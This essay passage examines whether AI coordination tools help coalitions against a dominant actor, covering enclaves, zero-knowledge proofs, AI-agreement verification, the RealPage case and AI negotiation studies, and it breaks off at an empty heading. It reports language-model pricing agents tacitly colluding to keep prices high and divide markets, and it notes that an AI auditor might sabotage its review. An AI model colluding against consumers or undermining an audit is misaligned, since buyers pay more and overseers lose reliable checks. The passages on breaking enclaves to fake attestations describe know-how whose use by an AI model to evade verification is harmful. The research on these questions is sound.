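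*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies how game theory changes when players can take a pill that erases chosen information, and others can see who takes it. In one example, two countries on the brink of war each send a general to inspect the other's bases. The generals see the secret weapons, negotiate the outcome that a war would have produced, and forget what they saw. Because neither country can use the visit to plan an attack, neither has to hide anything. This is almost exactly the remedy needed for Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, though the bargain itself still reveals something. If a general arrives confident and then concedes most of the disputed territory, people at home can guess what was on the other side's base.

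Another example resembles a coalition's position. A gang extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, because a reputation for violence makes later owners pay more. If all the owners visibly forget what the gang has done, violence no longer builds its reputation. In the new equilibrium, owners offer little and the gang accepts. An owner who forgets alone gains nothing. In practice, the owners would have to leave the decision to AI delegates that never see the news, and keep doing so even after a murder. Forgetting would also be a bad policy within a coalition, because it would erase the record of which members had cheated.

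For software, a secure enclave serves the same purpose as the pill. The attestation shows which program ran, and anyone can check the program's code to confirm that it deletes its data and has no other way to send the data out. Schlegel and Sun cite tests on one generation of Nvidia chips in which running a model in an enclave slowed it by at most 7%.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an inventor who needs an investor. The investor won't pay without seeing the invention but could then copy it, so the inventor shows nothing. Under an NDAI agreement (the name combines AI with NDA, or non-disclosure agreement), each side sends an AI delegate into an enclave. The investor's delegate has a fixed budget, which limits the cost of its mistakes. The inventor's delegate reveals everything, and the two bargain. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention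 and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes the session.

In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the inventor then has no reason to hold anything back. If the invention is worth £1 million with investment and the inventor could earn £400,000 without it, they split the remaining £600,000 equally, so the inventor gets £700,000 and the investor £300,000. A coalition could use the same arrangement to recruit members. A firm could show the coalition's delegate its finances and existing contracts, and if they didn't agree on terms, the coalition would retain none of that information.

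AI agents may not behave as the model assumes. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's delegate and used another model to score how much each revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the delegate knew about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No secure enclave | 0.30 |
| A message said it was in an enclave | 0.45 |
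| The message, and a check that confirmed it | 0.47 |
| The message, and a check that failed | 0.09 |

Reassuringly, all ten models became much more guarded when the check failed. But on average a successful check added almost nothing to an unverified claim that it was safe to talk, so an opponent might get a delegate to talk just by making that claim. The models also differed widely. With a successful check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o became far more secretive than it was with the message alone. Nothing ran in a real enclave, and newer models may respond more sensibly.

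Before this experiment, the researchers had given AI players of Diplomacy, the game that Cicero played, a way to negotiate under NDAI rules. They expected more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. A coalition can avoid part of the problem by having ordinary software, rather than the model, check the attestation and release the records only if it is valid. But a delegate that remains suspicious inside a genuine enclave will still bargain badly.

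### Proof without disclosure

Members could avoid handing over their records by using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A hospital could prove that its payments to the project total at least £40,000 without showing its balance or any other transaction. The guarantee comes from mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip. Researchers have built such proofs for the outputs of large language models and for audits of private training data.

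Zero-knowledge proofs have a narrower scope than an auditor. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that some checks that depend on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test, can't be zero-knowledge, however long the checker spends. Their proof uses a huge table of random bits with one row for each possible secret. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is which row. Suppose a dishonest prover picks a row at random and behaves as if it were all zeros. The checker can catch this only by looking up that row in the real table. A checker that does this will also look up an honest prover's row, and so learn the secret.

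Signatures avoid the problem because, if the outside source signs each answer, the prover can show that it holds validly signed answers supporting the claim without the checker having to ask the source anything. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every check of this kind, under standard cryptographic assumptions. For the hospitals, the bank would sign the statements and an independent engineer would sign a report that the promised computers exist. The coalition then has to trust the signers, who see the private information and could lie about it.

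A proof also covers only the claim that someone thought to specify. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but the product is an elephant. Similarly, a hospital could prove that none of its listed contracts is with the supplier, even though it deals with the supplier through a subsidiary. An AI auditor that read the contracts might notice the subsidiary and ask about it.

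Zero-knowledge proofs also require more computation. Stephenson and colleagues note that each additional property requires another heavy computation, whereas an auditor in an enclave runs at nearly normal speed and can keep asking questions. It probably makes sense to use proofs for payments, quantities and other facts that somebody can sign, and an auditor for questions that need judgement.

### Who owns the machine?

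An AI auditor's secrecy depends on the secure enclave it runs in. Researchers have broken such enclaves, including through physical access to the machine, so the risk to an audit depends on who owns the hardware.

If the inspected hospital owns the machine, the main risk is a false report, since the hospital already has its own records. A hospital that defeated the enclave could run its own version of the auditor, have it answer "no" to everything, and still produce a valid-looking attestation. If the coalition's organiser owns the machine, the report is safer but the hospital's records are more exposed. In an NDAI agreement, whichever side owned a broken enclave could read everything the other side's delegate had revealed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced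 states.

Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Neutral hosting. A cloud company runs the enclave, and the members demand evidence that the machine really is in that company's data centre.
- Tamper-proof enclosures. Scher and Thiergart describe one that destroys the chip if it detects interference.
- Joint custody. Both sides guard a small cluster of machines and inspect it together.
- Outside recording. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence of everything that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

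Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, and estimate the protection this would give if five cloud companies each held a piece and any three could reconstruct the whole. They assume that a single breach has a 0.5% chance of discovery, rising steeply with the number of conspirators to 4.4% for three companies. A company that is caught loses its confidential-computing business, which they value at about $7.5 billion. Three companies would gain by colluding only if the secret were worth more than about $1 billion.

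The estimate assumes that conspiracies attract extra attention. If the three breaches are no easier to discover together than separately, the chance of discovery is only 1.5% and the limit falls to about $340 million. That would still be more than enough for the hospitals, but it wouldn't protect a secret that could decide who controls an economy. A state can also threaten cloud companies as well as pay them. Neutral hosting also fails if the dominant actor is the cloud company or makes the chips.

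### Verifying agreements about AI

The most detailed plans for automated checking come from researchers who want states or companies to be able to limit AI development together. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch violations alone:

| Layer | What it would do | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Record what each AI chip runs, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
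| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips; unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
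| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Has precedents; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Look for hidden projects | Has precedents; hard for others to verify |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips at once, but that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. They thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in under two years. In the December 2026 forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a self-described non-expert still judged the technical tools unready to deploy. On this view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting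 data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it.

Progress has been slow partly because so few people work on the problem. Tom Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work on it full-time and that total spending so far is under £15 million. Milton runs Amodo, a British company that builds these tools, and is asking the government to fund the field.

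Some hardware exists. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the company is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips that uses network taps and recomputation (rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results match). Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Those results would be better evidence of readiness than forecasts.

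*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that laboratories aren't doing forbidden research, including the proposal closest to an AI auditor. An AI would read all of a laboratory's code, and perhaps its experiment logs, and report only apparent violations. Scher points to the difficulty of assuring outsiders that the review happens every time, and of ensuring that the AI resists attempts to trick it and doesn't sabotage the process itself.

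Hidden work is harder to catch. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading AI models needed less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. So a coalition could probably verify the promised use of a member's large data centre some years before it could rule out a small secret project. Rewards for informers look more promising than sensors for detecting such projects. An American programme for reporting securities fraud pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

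### Inspectors who work on site

People already do a version of the AI auditor's job. Scher notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced a similar arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Six METR staff now have access like that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

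This has the same basic design as the AI auditor, with wide access and a restricted report. The inspectors may also notice things that a list of yes-or-no questions would miss because nobody thought to ask about them. The power to redact is a compromise between transparency and security, and how well it works will depend on how narrowly Anthropic uses it.

The arrangement is too new to show whether embedded inspectors would catch a company determined to deceive them, and Anthropic is a willing host. It would also be hard to scale. At six inspectors per member, a coalition of 100 companies would need 600 inspectors, all of whom would remember what they had seen.

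## Have groups already been held together by software, and to what ends?

US landlords have used software that did several of the jobs a coalition would need done. The software, made by the Texas company RealPage, gathered their private records every night, calculated what each should charge, and tracked whether they complied. The US government accused RealPage and several large landlords of using the software to keep rents high.

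The fullest public account is the Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). This is the accuser's version, and RealPage denies any wrongdoing.

### How the rent software worked

Two of RealPage's programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, priced about 3 million apartments. They could draw on confidential records from more than 16 million, because landlords who used RealPage's other products also agreed to share data. According to the complaint, the daily routine was roughly this:

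1. Landlords' systems sent in signed rents, discounts, renewals and applications, most of which rivals couldn't otherwise see.
2. The program picked similar buildings nearby and used their leases to estimate the lowest and highest market rents. It never recommended a rent below the lowest figure, but it could go above the highest.
3. It compared the building's lettings with a forecast and recommended a change if they differed. Even when lettings were on track, it recommended a rise if competitors' rents had risen.
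4. It used competitors' leases to estimate how many tenants the landlord would lose at each rent, and so how far to move.
5. By 9:30 each morning, a property manager accepted the recommendation, kept the previous day's rent or chose another.

Refusing a recommended price took more work than accepting it. A manager could accept many recommendations at once, but had to justify each refusal in writing, and preferring another price wasn't a good enough reason. An adviser, usually from RealPage, reviewed the refusals and took disputes to the manager's boss. Landlords could also turn on a setting that automatically accepted changes within set limits, which by default were 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn this setting on with a limit of zero, so that the advisers would later only have to argue for raising the limit.

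Unlike deposits and fines, this pressure fell on junior staff inside each landlord's company. A coalition could use something similar when a member's leaders intend to keep their commitment but its staff don't follow through, for example if a hospital's purchasing office keeps renewing the old supplier's contract out of habit. It wouldn't help against a member whose leaders had decided to cheat.

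Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords set rents for new leases within 1% of the software's recommendation 40–50% of the time, within 2.5% nearly 60% of the time, and within 5% more than 85% of the time. The Department of Justice treats these figures as signs of heavy influence, but the 85% figure is weak evidence on its own. A manager who ignored the software would often come within 5%, or $75 on a rent of $1,500, because the previous day's rent and the local market limit everyone's choices.

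The landlords who used the software were also not strangers to one another. In 595 postal areas, five or fewer landlords managed more than half of the apartments. Landlords' executives also talked directly. In 2018, a director at Greystar, one of the largest landlords, told a counterpart at its competitor Willow Bridge which automatic settings Greystar used. In April 2020, more than 100 people joined a call that covered pricing and renewals. The Department of Justice also describes user groups in which landlords discussed how often they accepted RealPage's recommendations.

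### The charges and the settlements

The government alleged two illegal agreements. In one, landlords agreed to share confidential data for use in pricing each other's apartments. In the other, each landlord agreed with RealPage to use software that it knew would align rents. The second charge doesn't require any promise between landlords. The government also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this software, in which the company estimated its own share at 80% or more.

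A judge approved RealPage's settlement with the federal government in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage's programs may no longer use competing landlords' private data to recommend a rent, with narrow exceptions (Department of Justice, 2025, *Competitive Impact Statement*). RealPage may train its models only on data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. It must let landlords freely refuse recommendations, and a monitor will check on it for three years.

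WSOC-TV confirmed after the settlement that North Carolina's own case was still active, and a group of states has told the court that the federal deal doesn't end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In October 2026, another court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants in that case also deny wrongdoing, and Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site, notes that the court hasn't decided who was right.

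In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms had cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023. The estimate came from the administration that brought the case, and it covers more than RealPage. If the estimate is even roughly right, the payments to renters, which cover seven years, come to less than a tenth of one year's cost, too little to deter a profitable cartel.

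The government broke up the group by settling with members one at a time. Greystar agreed to stop using RealPage to set rents and to pay nine states $7 million. RealPage had to help the government pursue the landlords that hadn't settled. A dominant actor could break up a coalition in the same way, by offering easy terms to the first members to leave and using what they know against the rest.

### High prices without an agreement

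Pricing programs can also keep prices high without being instructed to cooperate. The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020), in which two simulated firms repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each firm's program kept a table of how profitable each price had been, given the prices in the previous round. It usually chose the most profitable price and occasionally tried others. The programs started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate.

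After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the firms typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition. The share was 85% in the main version, but fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The programs had also learned to punish price cuts temporarily. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both returned to the high price over the next few rounds.

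Assad and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), profit margins in places with two competing stations rose when both adopted the software, but not when only one did. A 2020 version of the study put the rise at 28% and found that it began about a year after both had adopted, which suggests the programs had to learn how to keep prices up.

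Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, reviewed in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise its own long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating, but the agents still settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above that level prices settled, and the agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war.

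Agents can also divide up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models acting as firms chose how much of several products to sell. They had a memory of past rounds but did not communicate directly, and they came to specialise in different products. The paper also cites work in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. A coalition of consumers who rely on AI delegates could be exploited in a similar way.

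### Why speed helps, and when it doesn't

A simple model explains why software helps such groups. Suppose *n* sellers share a profit of 100 in every period in which they all keep the price high. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole 100 once, and then nobody earns anything in the price war that follows. If a seller values next period's profit at δ times this period's, keeping the price high is worth (100/*n*)/(1 − δ). This is at least 100, so that undercutting doesn't pay, when

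δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

A period is the time the other sellers take to notice a price cut and respond. If sellers discount future profits by 10% a year, the model allows up to 11 of them to sustain the high price when a response takes a year, 126 when it takes a month, and about 3,800 when it takes a day.

Real groups fall far short of this, because the model leaves out mistakes, hidden discounts and new competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that laboratory experiments confirm that collusion is harder with more firms. Differences between members also matter. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1 different levels of patience and different access to competitors' past prices. Its theory predicts that the least patient agent has the strongest reason to undercut. In the two-seller case above, a firm so short of cash that its δ is 0.4 will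 undercut however patient the other firm is. Likewise, the coalition member closest to bankruptcy will probably be the first to accept an offer from the dominant actor.

Detecting defection quickly is useful only if the relationship continues. If a coalition has one chance to stop a dominant actor, it has no later period in which to punish a defector, so the discount factor δ is effectively zero. The experiments with pricing agents therefore provide decent evidence about a long boycott but very little about a single confrontation.

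### Organisations run by code

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) come closer to the self-executing contracts a coalition might use. A DAO keeps its money in a contract on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain. Members usually get one vote for each token they hold, and the contract carries out what they decide.

In November 2021, 17,437 people formed ConstitutionDAO to buy an early printed copy of the US Constitution at auction. They raised about $47 million in a week, which is evidence that software can bring strangers together quickly. They lost to the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who paid $43.2 million. Anyone could see how much the group had raised, and it had to hold some back for costs such as insurance, so a rival could estimate its highest bid. Contributors could get refunds, but transaction fees used up much of the money for small donors.

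Established DAOs have trouble getting members to vote. Compound, a lending service, has 10 million tokens. In July 2024, its members voted on moving 499,000 of them, then worth about $24 million, into a scheme run by a group of large token holders. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Members cast votes with only 13% of all tokens, and the winning side used fewer than 7%. Opponents called it a takeover, and the group dropped the plan days later in return for other promised benefits for token holders.

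Like Compound, other DAOs have a few powerful voters. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported in *Dissecting the DAO* (2022) that fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power in several major DAOs. Large holders can include exchanges that keep tokens for many customers, so the true concentration may be somewhat lower. Even so, selling votes to anyone who can pay is a poor design for a coalition against a richer opponent. It could give each member one vote instead, but would then have to check that every member is a real and separate person.

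### What a coalition could copy

Coordination was easier for the landlords and petrol stations because there were few of them in each local market, software could measure what they did, and higher prices paid off quickly. Their customers were mostly unaware of the arrangement and had no organisation of their own, so neither case shows that software can hold a group together while a powerful opponent tries to split it.

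A coalition resisting domination may have thousands of members, and its most important promises, such as refusing secret deals, may be impossible to measure. Its members also bear the burden now for a benefit that may arrive years later or never. A coalition can reduce these problems by choosing its commitments carefully. The ten hospitals could promise to move a fixed share of their spending away from the supplier each quarter, which is easy to check. They could also start by buying computers together at a discount, so that each has something to lose by leaving before the new software is ready.

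### When competition law forbids the coalition

US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good cause isn't a defence. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients at public expense, refused new cases until the city raised their pay, which it agreed to do within about two weeks. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the lawyers had broken the law, even though each had a small practice and they all faced one powerful buyer.

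Coalitions of firms therefore run a legal risk that other coalitions mostly don't. US statutes exempt trade unions and farmers' cooperatives, the constitution protects some political boycotts, and competition law doesn't stop states from forming alliances. The ten hospitals could probably develop software together lawfully, but jointly refusing to deal with the supplier would be much riskier. A supplier that proved an illegal boycott had harmed it could claim three times its losses, so a dominant company might use competition law to break up a coalition against it.

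The AI mediator could also be a problem because it uses every hospital's confidential figures. RealPage's programs used competitors' data in recommendations without handing over every lease, but the Department of Justice still objected to the use of that data. In its view, firms shouldn't set prices using insights from their competitors' confidential data. The hospitals would be safer if the mediator only divided the software bill and had no role in what they charge patients.

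The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge goes further and would bar the company from agreeing with other property managers, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product. It covers only one landlord and one kind of software, but a similar rule for hospitals could forbid the kind of joint switch they are planning. AI developers who agreed to pause together would face a related problem, because they would be competitors agreeing to limit what they produce. Governments can solve this by authorising the agreement, though that doesn't help if the government is the dominant actor.

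### The dual-use objection

Software that makes it easier to find partners, strike deals and check compliance in secret makes it easier for criminals too. Forethought, whose list of coordination tools appeared earlier, names price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots as possible uses, and worries that AI companies could collude against everyone else. It also suggests that automated enforcement could make people more selfish, because they would depend less on being trusted.

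Forethought nevertheless expects a net benefit from speeding up carefully chosen versions of these tools, mainly because it thinks the gains from coordination are very large and include helping the rest of society to organise against abuses. It also points out that small groups with clear interests already find each other fairly easily, which is why cartels and oligarchies exist. Easier coordination should therefore help large groups more. But Forethought says that nobody has yet worked out convincingly which versions are best.

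The RealPage case is evidence against relying on the market to produce this result. RealPage told landlords that its software could help them outperform competitors by 2–7%, which gave them good reason to pay for it. Each renter had far less at stake than a large landlord, and renters had no comparable tool. Renters got their money through lawyers and courts, eight years after the start of the period the settlement covers. If companies build coordination tools mainly for customers who can profit from them immediately, small groups of large firms will probably get the best ones first. This is a reason for public funders such as ARIA to pay for tools that suit large groups.

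A tool's design could also favour groups that can be open about their aims. Price-fixers and coup plotters have to hide theirs, whereas unions, treaty members and consumer boycotts usually don't. A tool could therefore publish the terms of every agreement but keep the signers' names secret until enough had joined. This would still protect members of an open coalition from early retaliation, but plotters would reveal their plans by publishing their terms.

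## Does the side with better AI gain more from the same tools?

If public funders succeed in giving every coalition member good coordination tools for free, the dominant actor will have them too, perhaps running on a better model. Whether the coalition gains more than the dominant actor depends on how much each side was losing to poor coordination, and on how much a better model helps when the two sides deal with each other.

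Coase's account of the firm suggests that easier coordination should help the coalition more, because a single organisation has less waste to remove. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. "Usable" resources are what a side has left after disputes, duplicated work and internal checking.

| | Coalition | Dominant actor |
|---|---|---|
| Total resources | 60 | 40 |
| Share lost to coordination before the tools | 50% | 20% |
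| Usable resources before | 30 | 32 |
| Share lost to coordination with the tools | 10% | 2% |
| Usable resources after | 54 | 39 |

The tools remove nine-tenths of the dominant actor's losses and only four-fifths of the coalition's. The coalition still gains more, 24 units compared with about 7, and goes from slightly behind to well ahead.

The coalition comes out ahead only because it had more resources to begin with. As coordination losses approach zero, the balance approaches 60 to 40, the ratio of total resources. A coalition with 45 units against 55 would also gain more from the tools than its opponent, but it would still be behind, by about 41 to 54.

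The lead of 54 to 39 is fairly fragile too. Any one of these changes would wipe it out:

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| The coalition's coordination losses fall less than expected | To 35% instead of 10% |
| Members leave and stay neutral | 27% of the coalition's resources |
| Members join the dominant actor | 13% of the coalition's resources |
| Bad terms transfer usable resources to the dominant actor | 14% of the coalition's usable resources |
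| The dominant actor grows and the coalition doesn't | Growth of 38% |

If the coalition has ten equal members, it falls behind when three of them leave, or when just two change sides.

### Obedient AI inside the dominant actor

The example assumes that the dominant actor stays the same size. Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that it wouldn't. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) In Coase's theory, the cost of management limits how large a firm can grow. Dai argues that much of this cost exists because employees and owners want different things, so managers have to check on staff, who may distort what they report. If every worker were an AI obedient to the chief executive, most of these costs would disappear and the firm could grow much larger.

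Dai expects this partly because a merger can remove a markup. Suppose a monopoly chip maker sells to a monopoly cloud company, production costs nothing, and customers buy 100 − *P* units at a price of *P*. If the companies act separately, the chip maker does best to charge 50 and the cloud company then charges 75, so they sell 25 units and earn 1,875 between them. If they merge, they charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500. Profit rises by a third and customers pay less, so this kind of concentration is hard to resist politically.

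Two independent companies could get the same result by contract, and AI delegates would make that contract easier to write. But each company would gain by misstating its costs to the other. As Dai points out, copies of one AI that share the same aims can ask each other for the truth. Coordination tools can remove most of a coalition's work of searching and drafting, but they leave the conflicts of interest between its members. Obedient AI removes such conflicts inside the dominant actor.

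If the cost of the ten hospitals' shared software grows with membership, even the best voluntary procedure will rarely get it built. A single owner of all ten, with obedient AI reporting each hospital's needs, would build it whenever it was worth building. For a project like this, it is very optimistic to assume that the coalition loses only 10% to coordination.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised two objections under Dai's post. First, loyal workers still have to communicate. In Shah's experience of large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too big and complex to understand, and disloyalty contributed little. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims are the larger problem, while Dai remained somewhat unsure. Second, laws already stop companies from becoming too powerful, so Shah worried more about a government that its citizens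 no longer control. Dai replied that countries which centralise their economies under one AI may outgrow those that refuse. Dai also conceded that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, which is a warning against predicting the future from theory.

Obedient AI would also remove conflicts inside each coalition member, so a hospital, for example, would be better run. Only conflicts between members would remain, which favours coalitions of a few large members over those of many small ones. The members could also put their resources under one jointly owned AI with an agreed goal. That would give them most of the dominant actor's advantage, but they would first have to agree on the goal and then trust the AI to keep to it.

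If Dai is right, a coalition's lead may be temporary. In the example, a dominant actor growing 5% a year faster than the coalition would catch up in under seven years.

### Better agents get better terms

Cheap negotiation also lets a powerful organisation bargain separately with people it used to ignore. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses AI agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Negotiating with each of them used to cost a large buyer more than it could save. Now an AI agent bargains with each supplier on the buyer's behalf, while the suppliers are no better organised than before.

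Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured what a better negotiator is worth. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Each then got an AI agent and a $100 budget. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the market where employees later exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

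Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each gap was 12–13%. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

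The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. A coalition member with a poor agent might therefore accept slightly bad terms from the dominant actor for years without looking for a better agent.

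Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. This suggests that the model matters more than the instructions. However, Liang and Xu cite a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which the strategy people wrote into the instructions was a central influence on results. A dominant actor could pay for both a better model and better instructions.

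Project Deal was a small trial among colleagues, who had little reason to exploit each other. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a more commercial setting, haggling over real products from electronics to houses. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, buyers got about 6% off the list price. The researchers then replaced one side's agent with each of three weaker models. Sellers using the weaker models took in 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst case, while buyers using them paid 1–2% more.

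Both figures understate the harm. A seller with costs of 80 that gets 90.5 instead of 100 loses almost half its profit, because its costs don't fall with the price. The discount at stake for the buyers was only 6%, and the two weakest lost about half of it. Some buyer agents also revealed their budgets when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. A coalition's delegate that revealed the size of a strike fund would do much more damage. These models are long out of date, though, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

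In the 60-to-40 example, suppose the coalition's members sell the dominant actor 20 units' worth of goods and labour each year, and weak agents cost them 9.5% of that. They hand over 1.9 units a year and lose their lead in about four years. A coalition that trades less with the dominant actor loses less this way, which is a reason to build up trade between its own members early.

### Does the advantage level off?

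A dominant actor might gain little from having a better model once the coalition's AI agents can negotiate competently.

There is good evidence that better models stop making outright blunders. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. They told every agent to refuse deals that would lose it money. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, at least one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations between the most basic models, 0.6% between mid-range ones and none between the best. Most of these mistakes came from the two models that couldn't reason step by step before answering.

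But an agent that avoids blunders can still get less than half of the gains from a good deal. GPT-5.2 took 65% of the gains when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, partly by holding out longer, and 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Liang and Xu conclude that the stronger of one company's models gets more, but that between companies, bargaining style can outweigh general ability.

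Patience had a much larger effect than the choice of model. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the main design could explain, although that was only about 15% of all the variation. Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining, which Liang and Xu use as a reference, shows why patience matters. Two sides take turns to propose how to divide a fixed gain. Side 1 values a deal in the next round at δ₁ times the same deal now, and side 2 at δ₂ times. Whoever proposes offers the other side just enough to make waiting pointless. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the shares that each side gets when it proposes, then *x*₁ = 1 − δ₂*x*₂ and *x*₂ = 1 − δ₁*x*₁, which gives

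*x*₁ = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both sides have a δ of 0.9, the proposer gets 53%. If side 1 has 0.9 and side 2 has 0.4, side 1 gets 94% when it proposes. The formula has no term for intelligence, so in theory, skill stops affecting the split once both sides play well.

This is less reassuring for a coalition than it sounds, because the dominant actor can usually wait longer for a deal than a hospital close to insolvency can. Current models reduce this disadvantage by splitting gains more evenly than the theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the gains, but the AI buyers got 40%. If future agents bargain more as the theory predicts, an impatient coalition member could do worse than today, even with an agent as good as its opponent's.

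A member could tell its delegate to bargain as if it were patient. Liang and Xu point out that an owner can write any level of patience into its agent's instructions, regardless of how much it actually loses from delay. But in their experiment, both agents knew and accepted both figures. A real opponent would try to find out how long the member can actually hold out. A shared reserve that supports the neediest members would be more convincing, and the coalition wouldn't need a better model to set one up. Liang and Xu don't test the value of an alternative supplier or partner, because both sides in their experiment get nothing if they fail to agree.

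Haggling over one contract also leaves limited room for skill. Breaking up a coalition leaves much more, because a clever agent can choose which member to approach, when, and with what offer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that greater capability can amplify strategic exploitation, for example when an agent uses private knowledge of the other side's limits to set its opening offer. The advantage of better AI therefore probably levels off much sooner for routine contracts than for strategy.

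None of these experiments tests that directly, because each deal had only two sides and no coalition faced a single stronger agent. In CT-Bench, coded contracts greatly helped the weaker player, but that player was weaker because of its position on the board, and both players used the same model.

### Can a coalition copy a stronger opponent?

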